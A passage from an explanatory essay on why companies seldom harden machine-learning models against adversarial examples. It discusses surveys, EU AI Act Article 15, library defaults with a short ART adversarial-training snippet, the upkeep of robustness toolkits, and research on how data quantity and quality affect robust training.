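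Pentera's findings also call for caution because it sells security testing, and a finding that large companies have money but lack tools and testing methods suits its business. (A Pentera director wrote an article in The Hacker News with the same figures, so it isn't independent confirmation.) Another reason for caution is that the questions were about AI infrastructure in general. When Pentera asked which AI-related attacks companies included in their security tests, the options were prompt injection, AI-generated phishing, misconfigured AI services and unauthorised use of AI tools. An executive whose team had tested a classifier against adversarial examples would have had no obvious option to choose.

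The survey does identify one outside source of pressure, insurers. Of the executives, 44% said their insurer requires proof of a penetration test, a simulated break-in, on their AI systems, and 48% had adopted at least one security product because an insurer required it. Large companies evidently do respond to outside demands, but a company can pass a penetration test without anyone computing an adversarial example. In the study by Mink and colleagues, the penetration tests that some participants described were tests of the infrastructure.

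### Whether European law creates the missing demand

The EU's AI Act could require companies to harden their models even though their clients don't ask for it. *Article 15* of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and medical devices. These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state how accurate they are.

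The word "robustness" is misleading here, because the paragraph that deals with it, paragraph 4, is about errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Adversarial examples come under cybersecurity in paragraph 5, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws.

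Article 15 doesn't require adversarial training or mention any particular method. Adversarial training would be one of several preventive measures that a company has to consider but may reject. The law firm Lewis Silkin likewise sees an element of proportionality in paragraph 5, since solutions only have to suit the risks and circumstances. The Commission's non-binding summary omits the words "where appropriate", which makes the duty sound stricter, but it adds that companies should tailor solutions to the risk.

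The word "appropriate" can also support requiring hardening. According to *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, the Act requires providers to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. If hardening became normal for some kind of system, such as image classifiers in medical devices, a regulator could reasonably object to a model without it. No regulator has had to decide such a case, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

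Article 15 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble lists delays in preparing technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

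These standards matter because Article 15 is so general. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but may comply in other ways. The draft for paragraph 5, known as prEN 18282, is *Artificial intelligence* (2026) by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Public comment on it ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), with a formal vote to follow. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was also out for comment in May. The quality management standard was further along, but in June, after its formal vote had closed, it was still unpublished and not harmonised, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

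The structure of prEN 18282 gives a fair idea of what a team would have to do. Take a company that sells software for ranking job applications, and suppose that the final version keeps this structure. The work might go like this:

1. Describe the circumstances. Anyone can upload a CV, and recruiters read only the 50 that the model ranks highest.
2. Identify vulnerabilities and threats. An applicant can add keywords in white text, which the model reads and the recruiter doesn't see. This is an evasion attack.
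3. Assess the risk. The attack costs nothing and can push better candidates out of the top 50.
4. Choose measures. The company could discard invisible text before the model reads the CV, have recruiters check a random sample, or use adversarial training on CVs with added keywords.
5. Test them. Someone attacks the system, records what the attacker was assumed to know, and compares the result with criteria for acceptance.
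6. Document the choices and the reasons for them.

If discarding invisible text stops the attack in step 5, the company can reasonably leave the model's training alone. The draft also allows alternatives where a particular technique is "not reasonably attainable", provided the company justifies them in its technical documentation, so even a method that the final standard recommended would not be strictly compulsory. But somebody at the company would then have to examine the threat, choose a response and write down the reasons, work that Mink and colleagues found was nobody's assigned job.

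By contrast, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, names adversarial training and randomized smoothing and discusses their drawbacks, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use them. A client could still write such guidance into a contract, which would give a team the explicit request it now lacks.

The AI Act will also leave out many of the models that attackers have most reason to target. It classifies systems mainly by the harm they could do to people's safety and rights, so an ordinary spam filter is not high-risk. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The company at the start of this section would gain $200,000 a year from hardening its fraud classifier, but Article 15 would not require it to do so.

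## The view that common libraries do not offer robust methods

Practitioners mostly train models with general-purpose libraries such as scikit-learn, XGBoost or PyTorch, which do standard training unless the user sets up something else. Few people write their own training methods. According to this view, a team whose library has no option for making models robust therefore won't do it, even if the team understands the threat well and its managers ask for a robust model.

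Some practitioners would start with their usual tools. One data scientist told Mink and colleagues that they would first look for a Python package with built-in protection. An engineer who deployed models on Google Cloud would have looked through Google's own functions first. Many of the 21 practitioners agreed that defences built into tools they already used would help a great deal, but none of them knew of any defence tool.

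"Offering" a method can mean that the code exists, that practitioners can find it, that someone maintains it, or that the library applies it by default. The view is right in only some of these senses.

### What the general libraries do by default

In scikit-learn, XGBoost and Keras, a practitioner usually passes the data and their labels to a method called `fit`, which minimises the loss on the unmodified data. The Trainer class from Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes popular libraries for them, does much the same. None of these routines adds adversarial perturbations to the inputs unless the user supplies code to generate them.

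PyTorch users typically write the training loop themselves, which makes adversarial training fairly easy to add. PyTorch computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels in the same way as the gradient with respect to the weights, so the PGD attack takes about a dozen extra lines, though the loop also runs without them.

Many teams download a pretrained network and adapt it to their own data instead of training from scratch, so the default weights matter as much as the default training. The usual ImageNet weights in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, come from training without adversarial attacks. Anyone can upload a hardened model to Hugging Face, but a practitioner has to search for it specifically. RobustBench ranks hardened CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and offers many of them for download. A team that wants to sort photographs of machine parts would still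 have to adapt such a model, and standard training does nothing to preserve its robustness.

### Hardening an image classifier

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free Python library of attacks and defences that works with PyTorch, Keras, scikit-learn, XGBoost and several other libraries. For a PyTorch model that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training takes three statements:

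```python
# Wrap the existing model so that ART can compute its gradients
classifier = PyTorchClassifier(model=model, loss=loss, optimizer=optimizer,
    input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0, 1))
# Choose the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, with its budget and step size
trainer = AdversarialTrainerMadryPGD(classifier, eps=8/255, eps_step=2/255)
# Train
trainer.fit(x_train, y_train)
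```

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.trainer* lists the trainer's defaults as seven attack steps, batches of 128 images and 205 passes through the training set. On CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 80,000 updates.

The code sets the budget explicitly because ART's default would be disastrous here. The default is 8, in steps of 2, which suits pixel values from 0 to 255. PyTorch users usually scale pixels to between 0 and 1, and on that scale a budget of 8 lets the attack turn any photograph into any other. The network can't learn to tell a cat from a truck if the attack can make them identical. (ART's trainer for certified defences, in the same module, has defaults for pixels from 0 to 1.)

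This trainer also takes the whole training set as a single array. For CIFAR-10 the array is about 0.6 gigabytes, but 200,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels take up roughly 120 gigabytes, more than most machines can hold in memory. ART's general-purpose `AdversarialTrainer` can load images a batch at a time, but by default it attacks only half of each batch. To train on attacked images alone, as Mądry and colleagues did, a team has to set the ratio to 1.

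ART includes several newer methods, but most of them require more of the user. TRADES, for example, has a parameter that weighs robustness against clean accuracy, and the user must choose its value because ART has no default. A faster method called Fast is Better than Free needs only a budget, but the developers warn that how well it works depends on details such as the learning rate schedule. For adversarial training in general, they recommend "very careful evaluations" in each case.

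Such an evaluation can also go wrong through copying. SecML-Torch, another toolkit, comes with a short example that attacks a trained classifier with 100 steps of PGD and computes its robust accuracy. That example limits the attack to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.4. The training code above lets each of 3,072 pixel values change by 8/255, which can add up to a length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

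A team that pasted the two examples together would test its model against changes less than a quarter as long as those it trained on, and would probably overestimate the model's robustness.

An experienced PyTorch user can avoid all of these mistakes. The code for image classifiers exists and is short, but running it safely requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Hardening a boosted tree model

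Many models for fraud and credit risk are not neural networks. They are gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost builds. Such a model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which compares features with thresholds. (The "gradient" in the name refers to how training chooses each new tree. It has nothing to do with gradients with respect to the input.)

Suppose a fraud model has two trees. One adds 0.4 to the fraud score if the payment is above €500 and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. The other adds 0.3 if the account is less than 30 days old and subtracts 0.3 otherwise. A payment of €510 from a 20-day-old account scores 0.7, and so does a payment of €509. The gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the model isn't robust, because at €500 the score drops to −0.1 and the payment goes through.

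An attacker or a tester can find that threshold by trying different amounts. In a tutorial, RBC Borealis, the research institute behind the AdverTorch toolkit, puts an XGBoost classifier into a wrapper for black-box models and searches for small changes that alter its predictions. ART also supports XGBoost, but the base class for its training defences requires a classifier that supplies loss gradients, which a tree model can't do. A team can therefore use ART to attack its XGBoost model but not to give it the same adversarial training as a neural network.

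One workaround is to attack the finished model, add the adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and train again. OpenAttack's *Adversarial Trainning* [sic] describes this procedure for a toolkit that attacks text classifiers. But the retrained model has new thresholds, which nobody has attacked yet. Mądry and colleagues instead repeated the attack at every update when they trained neural networks.

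Robust tree learners instead account for the attack when they choose thresholds. Suppose the training data contain four legitimate payments (€200, €300, €400 and €495) and four fraudulent ones (€510, €515, €700 and €900). Fraudsters can lower an amount by up to €20.

| Rule | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Block payments above €500 | 0 | 2 (the frauds of €510 and €515 slip under the threshold) |
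| Block payments above €450 | 1 (the legitimate payment of €495) | 1 |

An ordinary learner picks a threshold of €500 because it makes no errors on the unaltered data. A robust learner compares the worst cases for each threshold and picks €450. In practice, a robust learner has to make this comparison for every candidate threshold in every tree, so its developers have to change the algorithm that grows the trees, which an XGBoost user can't do from outside the library.

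The claim that common libraries don't offer robust methods is close to the truth for tree models, because robust tree learners exist mostly as research code. A team that adopted one would also have to set a separate limit on how much an attacker can change each feature, since €20 and 20 days are not comparable and a fraudster can change the amount of a payment much more easily than the age of an account.

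### More attacks than defences, and few active projects

Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, surveyed robustness toolkits on GitHub. They started with 11 known toolkits, found 334 more candidates using 43 search terms, and kept 17 of these, for a total of 28. They counted a repository as active if its main branch had at least one commit (a saved change to the code) in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and one had been archived (made read-only) by its owner.

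These are the eight with the most stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them:

| Toolkit | Stars | First and last commit | Attacks | Defences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 2016–2023 | 18 | 1 | Inactive |
| ART | 5,784 | 2017–2025 | 74 | 37 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 2019–2025 | 16 | 0 | Inactive |
| Foolbox | 2,936 | 2017–2024 | 55 | 0 | Inactive |
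| PromptBench | 2,771 | 2023–2024 | 7 | 0 | Archived |
| Torchattacks | 2,135 | 2019–2023 | 34 | 0 | Inactive |
| AdvBox | 1,409 | 2018–2022 | 12 | 5 | Inactive |
| AdverTorch | 1,363 | 2018–2022 | 30 | 7 | Inactive |

The counts for all 28 toolkits add up to 585 attacks and 116 defences, with many methods appearing in more than one toolkit. Fifteen of the toolkits have no listed defence, so most of this software measures a weakness without repairing it. Those fifteen include four of the five active toolkits (SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, ASTRA-RL and LLMart), which leaves ART as the only active toolkit with any listed defence.

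The figure of fifteen is probably a little too high. OpenAttack counts as having no defences even though its documentation explains how to train on adversarial examples, and Owotogbe and colleagues mark four of the fifteen as supporting the training phase. But many of the 116 defences don't change how a model is trained. Training methods account for 41% of the defence types, and methods that clean up inputs beforehand for 33%.

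These projects tend not to stay active for long. Excluding the archived repository, Owotogbe and colleagues estimate a median of 40.63 months from a project's first commit until it counts as inactive. They estimate that 92.44% of projects are still active after one year and 30.42% after five. The same paper also has lower estimates, with a median of 34.7 months and 25.5% still active after five years, but does not include an explanation for the difference. The medians differ by 5.9 months, or almost exactly 180 days, so the lower figures probably run to a project's last commit and the higher ones to the end of the 180-day wait that follows it.

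A toolkit can stop working when the software it depends on changes. AdverTorch was developed under Python 3.6 and PyTorch 0.4.1 and 1.0.0, versions from 2018 or earlier, and a team on a current version of PyTorch may have to repair it before it runs. Even ART's users can wait a long time for help. Its 903 closed issues (bug reports and requests) stayed open for an average of 173 days, compared with less than 52 days for each of the other four active projects.

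But an inactive repository may still work. AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard attack, counts as inactive, which is arguably an advantage because researchers can only compare robust accuracy across years if the attack stays the same. Stars don't show how often people install a toolkit or whether a company runs a private copy, and older projects have had more time to collect them. The survey also covers only Python projects on GitHub and includes at most ten results from each search, so it probably missed some small or specialised tools.

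### From research code to a working combination

Owotogbe and colleagues left out repositories that only reproduce a single paper or collect loose scripts. Many defences exist only in such repositories. P16, an engineer who worked on automated transcription, told Mink and colleagues that reproducing papers' results "is never straightforward".

In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) selected 35 papers from the past 12 years on defences against evasion, poisoning, privacy leaks, model theft and related problems, to see how often the published code works. Eleven had no public code. The researchers excluded four more because the code was for tabular data and *Landseer* deals with images. Of the remaining 20, they reproduced 14 to within 3% of the published results, sometimes after small repairs such as replacing outdated packages. The other six had bugs they couldn't fix.

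The researchers got 14 of 35 defences to work, or 40%. Among the defences they tried to run, the share was 70%, which is better than P16's remark suggests. But getting the code running was their project, and a practitioner with a deadline would probably give up sooner.

Defences that work individually may interfere with each other. A hospital might want a diagnostic model that resists evasion, reveals nothing about individual patients and carries a watermark, a set of deliberately unusual answers that let the owner recognise a stolen copy. Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of 11 tools. For each one, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and checked whether adding a tool changed clean accuracy or any of the other protections by more than 2%.

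Adversarial training conflicted with watermarking, a privacy method, a method for explaining predictions and the removal of backdoors after training. Earlier researchers had also found that it conflicts with watermarking, because it suppresses most watermarks. But when the researchers removed outliers from the data before adversarial training, both protections improved considerably. A defence can therefore help or harm depending on the stage at which a team applies it.

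More than 95% of combinations of tools applied before or during training showed what the researchers call interference, a term that covers improvements as well as conflicts. The researchers also kept each tool's original optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, so some of the conflicts may come from mismatched optimisers. The results may not carry over to other models. For example, two earlier studies reported no conflict between adversarial training and fingerprinting, which identifies a stolen model by its decision boundary, whereas Sharma and colleagues found one.

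This makes it harder for a common library to offer robust methods well. Its developers could add adversarial training, watermarking and privacy protection as separate functions, but users would reasonably expect functions from the same library to work together.

### Whether a built-in option would change much

A lack of code can't be the main reason that teams don't harden their image classifiers. ART has existed since 2017 and is still active. It is known among people who follow the subject, and gained 837 stars in 2025, up from 614 in 2019, while CleverHans's annual gain fell from 972 to 221. Two of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed worked on classifying images, and at most one of them had implemented a defence. That is a very small sample, but both had a suitable tool available.

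It's less clear whether ART is hard to find, because most of the 21 had probably never searched for a defence tool. The interviews show that people who aren't looking for such a tool don't hear about ART. Someone who looked for a Python package, as the data scientist planned to, might well find it within minutes.

The view explains more about practitioners who work with other kinds of model. At least seven of the 21 predicted quantities such as sales, property values or economic figures, but ART's training defences are for classifiers. Owotogbe and colleagues found that 46% of toolkits target deep learning and only 18% traditional machine learning. A practitioner with a sales forecast or a boosted tree model could search diligently and still find only research code.

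Hardening by default would make the biggest difference, because it would also protect the models of people who have never heard of evasion. But it is hard to justify. Library developers can't choose a perturbation budget for data they have never seen, and users would lose some clean accuracy even if nobody attacks their models. The developers of PyTorch and XGBoost therefore have good reasons to keep standard training as the default, even if they take the threat seriously.

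An option that users have to switch on is more realistic, and it would help teams that already want a robust model, especially those that use tree models. It might also make more people aware of adversarial attacks. P10, a research scientist in speech recognition, thought that a mention of these attacks in a library as popular as TensorFlow would reach many people. But users would still have to choose a budget and test the result, and they have little reason to do so unless someone asks for a robust model.

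Adding a warning to the documentation would take less work. Many analysts in the Microsoft interviews believed that such libraries were already safe. A sentence next to `fit`, saying that it does not protect against deliberately altered inputs, could correct that belief, though the warning alone wouldn't make any model more robust.

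## The view that ordinary data are too few or too poor for robust training

Adversarial training also needs suitable data, which a software library can't supply. A company's few thousand labelled records may be enough to train an accurate model but not a robust one. The records may also contain errors and ambiguous cases that would undermine adversarial training but not standard training. If so, a team that tried adversarial training would get a poor result and go back to its usual model.

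Too little data and poor data are separate problems. The remedy for the first is to collect more examples, but a team with poor examples may do better to discard some.

### Why a robust model can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust accuracy can take many more training examples than clean accuracy. Their proof concerns an artificial problem with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and inputs with $d$ features. Every example is the centre of its class plus random noise:

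$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma z$$

The two centres are $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$, $z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Each centre has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its features are typically about 1 in size, while $\sigma$ can grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. The noise in any single feature is much larger than the signal, but over thousands of features the signal adds up and the noise mostly cancels.

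A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. If the inputs have $d = 3{,}072$ features, as CIFAR-10 photographs do, every feature of the centre is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 4.5$, then a single training example gives a classifier that is wrong on only about 0.4% of new inputs.

Against an attacker who can change every feature by 0.25, the same classifier is nearly useless, with an error rate of about 41%. Its weights are 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, so their average size is about 3.7, and most of that is noise. This noise does little harm on an ordinary new input because it is independent of the noise in the input. But the attack lowers the score by 0.25 × 3.7, or about 0.92, per feature, which is nearly all of the roughly 1 per feature that an unaltered input scores. Averaging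 more examples reduces the noise in the weights, and the error under attack falls to about 11% with two examples and about 0.6% with four.

Schmidt and colleagues showed that, unless the budget is tiny, the number of examples $n$ that robust accuracy requires in this problem satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

for some constants $c$ and $c'$, whereas clean accuracy requires one example. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so it's tempting to conclude that a team with small photographs needs 55 times as much data. But the formula also contains $\varepsilon^2$, which is 0.0625 in the example above and brings the 55 down to about 3.5. (That fits the four examples quite well.) The constants and the logarithm, which is about 8 here, leave the factor open even for this artificial problem.

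The growth rate is more informative than the factor. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many features as a CIFAR-10 photograph, so robust training would need about seven times as many examples at the same attack budget. The lower bound also applies to every learning method, so with too few examples, none can get the error under attack much below 50%, the error rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

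Other kinds of data require fewer examples for robust training. Suppose every feature is exactly 1 or −1 and the attacker can change it by less than 1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value then undoes the attack, so one example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white. A fixed layer that did roughly this rounding greatly reduced the number of images the network needed. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference.

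### How many images robust training took in practice

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers. For each subset size they kept the best result over several training budgets, so that one badly chosen setting would not be mistaken for a lack of data. The networks needed considerably more training images to reach any given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without an attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

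*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports higher robust accuracy when supervised training used more labelled images. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the best supervised method reached 32.5% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, and with 36,000 it reached 55.5%. On SVHN, with a smaller perturbation budget, the figures were 66.0% for 1,000 images and 86.2% for 61,000.

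Even the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images seems small for this purpose. A network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on it withstood the attack on nearly all of the training images but on only 47% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was about 87%. (The paper calls this figure the test error, evidently by mistake.)

Training for longer makes the gap worse. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes. Robust accuracy peaked at 54.4% after 91 passes and fell to 45.3% by the end, a decline known as robust overfitting. Clean accuracy fell by only about two points, so a team that watched only clean accuracy could easily miss the drop. In standard training, it's common to train for as long as possible. Stopping early prevents most of the damage, but it requires setting aside images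 for checking, which is a real sacrifice for a team that has only a few thousand.

Teams often stretch a small dataset by adding altered copies of its images, for example with a patch cut out or the colours shifted, but this doesn't help robustness much either. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that two popular schemes of this kind, which improve clean accuracy in standard training, gave essentially no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues mention one scheme, designed for adversarial training, that works better when a team has no other extra data.

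### Extra examples without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset, and several groups independently found in 2019 that the extra examples often don't need them. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain that a model fails under attack only if it was wrong to begin with or if the attack changes its answer. If a model misclassifies 10% of unaltered inputs and an attack changes its answer on 30%, its error under attack is at most 40%. Checking whether an answer changes doesn't require the correct label, so a team can train the model to give stable answers on unlabelled data.

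In the artificial problem of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example is enough if there are also enough unlabelled ones. The method of Zhai and colleagues uses a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $d$ to find the line along which the data spread out most, which passes through the two class centres. The labelled example shows which end of the line belongs to which class. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with another method, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ is enough, which is about as many as when all the examples are labelled.

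For real images, Carmon and colleagues used a simple procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let it label the unlabelled images.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

Robust training on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images from the web gave a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier model trained on CIFAR-10 alone. On SVHN, 531,000 extra images without labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and the true labels would have added only another 0.4 points. The extra data didn't produce robustness on their own, since standard training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 set gave a clean accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of zero.

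Uesato and colleagues report the largest gain, 21.7 points. They started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, added 32,000 unlabelled ones, and reached 54.1%. This is about 94% of the gain that the same images brought with labels. (The paper gives 97.6%, which appears to be the ratio of the two final accuracies, not of the two gains.)

But these unlabelled images were ordinary CIFAR-10 images with their labels removed. People had already checked that each one showed a single object from one of the ten classes. When the researchers instead used the same number of images from a web collection, the gain fell to 16.2 points. That was still a large improvement, but the web collection was an unusually good match because CIFAR-10 is a subset of it.

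Web images helped less when the labelled data included all of CIFAR-10. Adding 200,000 of them raised robust accuracy under the strongest attack from 52.6% to 53.4% on the same type of network. Uesato and colleagues report an improvement of nearly four points, but most of it came with a network about three times as deep. With 500,000 web images, robust accuracy fell to 49.0% and clean accuracy dropped by more than seven points, probably because many of the additional images belonged to none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues saw no such drop with 500,000 images from the same collection, possibly because they had trained the classifier that selected the images to recognise irrelevant ones.

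### Generated images

A team can also train a generator on the images it has and use it to produce more. Wang and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. For CIFAR-10, they trained it only on the 50,000 training images. They kept the number of training steps for the classifier the same however many generated images they added, so the gains below don't come from longer training.

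| Generated images added | Robust accuracy at the best point in training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Training with half a million generated images eliminated robust overfitting. A larger network trained for longer on 50 million images reached 70.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% clean accuracy. These results weaken the claim that CIFAR-10 is too small. The generator learned only from the original 50,000 images, so they must have contained more useful information than adversarial training had extracted.

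It is much less clear that generated images help with a small specialised dataset. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10. A generator trained on those images alone raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while one trained on the full ImageNet collection, of which TinyImageNet is a small part, raised it to 31.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from a far larger set of closely related images. TinyImageNet also differs from CIFAR-10 in other ways, so the number of images per class may not be the only reason the first generator helped so little.

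A factory that sorts photographs of machine parts can collect hundreds of thousands of unlabelled photographs from a camera above the production line. These come from the same source as the photographs it needs to sort, so the factory is better placed than the researchers were with their web images. A clinic with 2,000 scans of a rare disease is much worse placed, because it has few unlabelled scans, the web has hardly any, and no one is likely to have trained a generator on a large collection of them. The clinic could start from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet and continue adversarial training on its own scans. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues list such a model at 57.4% accuracy under attack, although an attack with 1,000 restarts reduced this to 52.9% on a tenth of the test images. Scans look less like ImageNet photographs than CIFAR-10 images do, so the clinic should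 expect lower accuracy.

### What the hard half of a dataset does

A team with plenty of examples may still have a problem with their quality. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) scores each training image by how reliably a network learns it. The score is the share of adversarial training passes after which the network correctly classifies an attacked version of the image, so an image classified correctly after 150 of 200 passes scores 0.75. The scores vary with the set-up, but different networks and training methods rank the images in much the same order.

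The researchers then split CIFAR-10 into two equal halves. Within each class, every image in the high-quality half ranked above every image in the low-quality half. They trained the same network on each half and compared the results. In further experiments they removed more and more images, starting with the lowest-ranked, and compared this with removing the same number at random.

Low-quality images caused most of the robust overfitting. Adversarial training on the high-quality half of the dataset produced almost none. Starting from the full dataset, removing about the worst 30% of images eliminated robust overfitting under PGD training, but removing images at random did not. Removing up to 40% of the images, worst first, lowered robust accuracy by less than one point.

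Low-quality images also make a model look more robust than it is. When Dong and colleagues removed these images, the gap between robust accuracy under PGD and under the stronger AutoAttack shrank. In their tests, GAIRAT, a published training method that puts extra emphasis on hard examples, scored 59.5% under PGD, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial training, but 32.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.1%. A team with messy data that tests only with PGD could therefore deploy a model believing it had become more robust when it had become less so.

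The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy shrank as well. When the researchers trained only on the best tenth of the images, adversarial and standard training gave about the same clean accuracy, partly because standard training got worse. Hard images are valuable in standard training, where the low-quality half gave higher clean accuracy than the high-quality half. Dong and colleagues therefore advise against simply deleting such images. They add that most of them are ambiguous rather than mislabelled, for example because the object is hard to make out.

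"Low quality" here means "hard for adversarial training", so adversarial training does badly on such images by definition. In the experiments, training on these images also reduced robust accuracy on the test images. A team would have to run adversarial training to find out how much of its own data is low quality in this sense.

### What a wrong label does

In theory, wrong labels should harm adversarial training more than standard training. Suppose a bank's data contain fraudulent payments of €700, €705 and €710, but the bank recorded the €705 payment as legitimate because nobody reported it. A flexible model may learn the mistake and let through payments between, say, €702.50 and €707.50. Few future frauds will fall into that narrow gap by chance, so the model's accuracy on unaltered payments hardly drops.

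If a fraudster can change an amount by up to €20 in either direction, any fraud between €682.50 and €727.50 can reach the gap. That range is nine times as wide as the gap itself. If the bank uses adversarial training, the model is trained to answer "legitimate" everywhere from €685 to €725, because the method applies an example's label to its whole neighbourhood. The correct labels at €700 and €710 require the answer "fraud" over much of the same range, and no model can give both answers for the same amount.

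Some experiments support this view. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, deliberately mislabelled part of a simple two-class version of MNIST. As networks fitted the wrong labels, their error under attack rose sharply, while their error on unaltered images rose much more slowly. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD training failed to converge when 80% of the examples had random labels, although a business would rarely have data that bad.

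Adversarial training can even create label noise from correct labels. An attack can make a photograph of a cat look slightly like a dog, but training still uses the label "cat" with full certainty. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to this mismatch, and shows that giving the altered images softer labels, based on the model's own probabilities, reduces the overfitting considerably.

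The best test of realistic amounts of label noise, however, suggests that it does little harm to robustness. Uesato and colleagues mislabelled some of the extra CIFAR-10 images used in adversarial training. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 1% to 20%, and it fell by less than ten points when half the labels were wrong. In standard training with wrong labels from a poor classifier, clean accuracy fell much faster, by nearly eight points for every ten points of noise. The researchers think that a mislabelled image still teaches the network to keep its answer stable under small changes to the image, and that adversarial training mostly lacks this stability. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because robust accuracy starts lower and has less room to fall, and 4,000 of the images kept their correct labels throughout. Still, a team with 5%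 or 10% of its labels wrong probably doesn't have to correct them all before it can make an image classifier more robust.

### Business records

Most of these findings come from a few image collections. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness and found that most ran their tests only on images. They warn that the findings may not hold for other kinds of data. Many companies mainly have tables of customers, payments or claims, for which the problems look rather different.

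The argument about quantity is weaker for tabular data. A credit application might have 30 fields, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5, a tenth of the figure for a CIFAR-10 photograph. If Schmidt and colleagues' result applied to such data, a bank with a few hundred thousand applications would probably have enough for robust training. Rounding doesn't help with yes/no fields, though, because an applicant who lies about owning a house changes the answer completely.

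Credit records are likely to be more ambiguous than photographs. Two applicants can fill in the form identically, and one repays the loan while the other doesn't. Both records are correct, but the form lacks the information that would tell the applicants apart. Dong and colleagues suspect that adversarial training may not be feasible where ambiguous data are common, as they seem to be in credit records.

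Classes can also lie too close together. Xiong and colleagues list the distance between classes among the properties that robustness depends on. In the earlier boosted tree example, no threshold can correctly classify both the legitimate payment of €495 and the fraud of €510 under attack, and more records of the same kind would not change that. The bank would need to add a feature that fraudsters can't easily alter, such as the age of the account.

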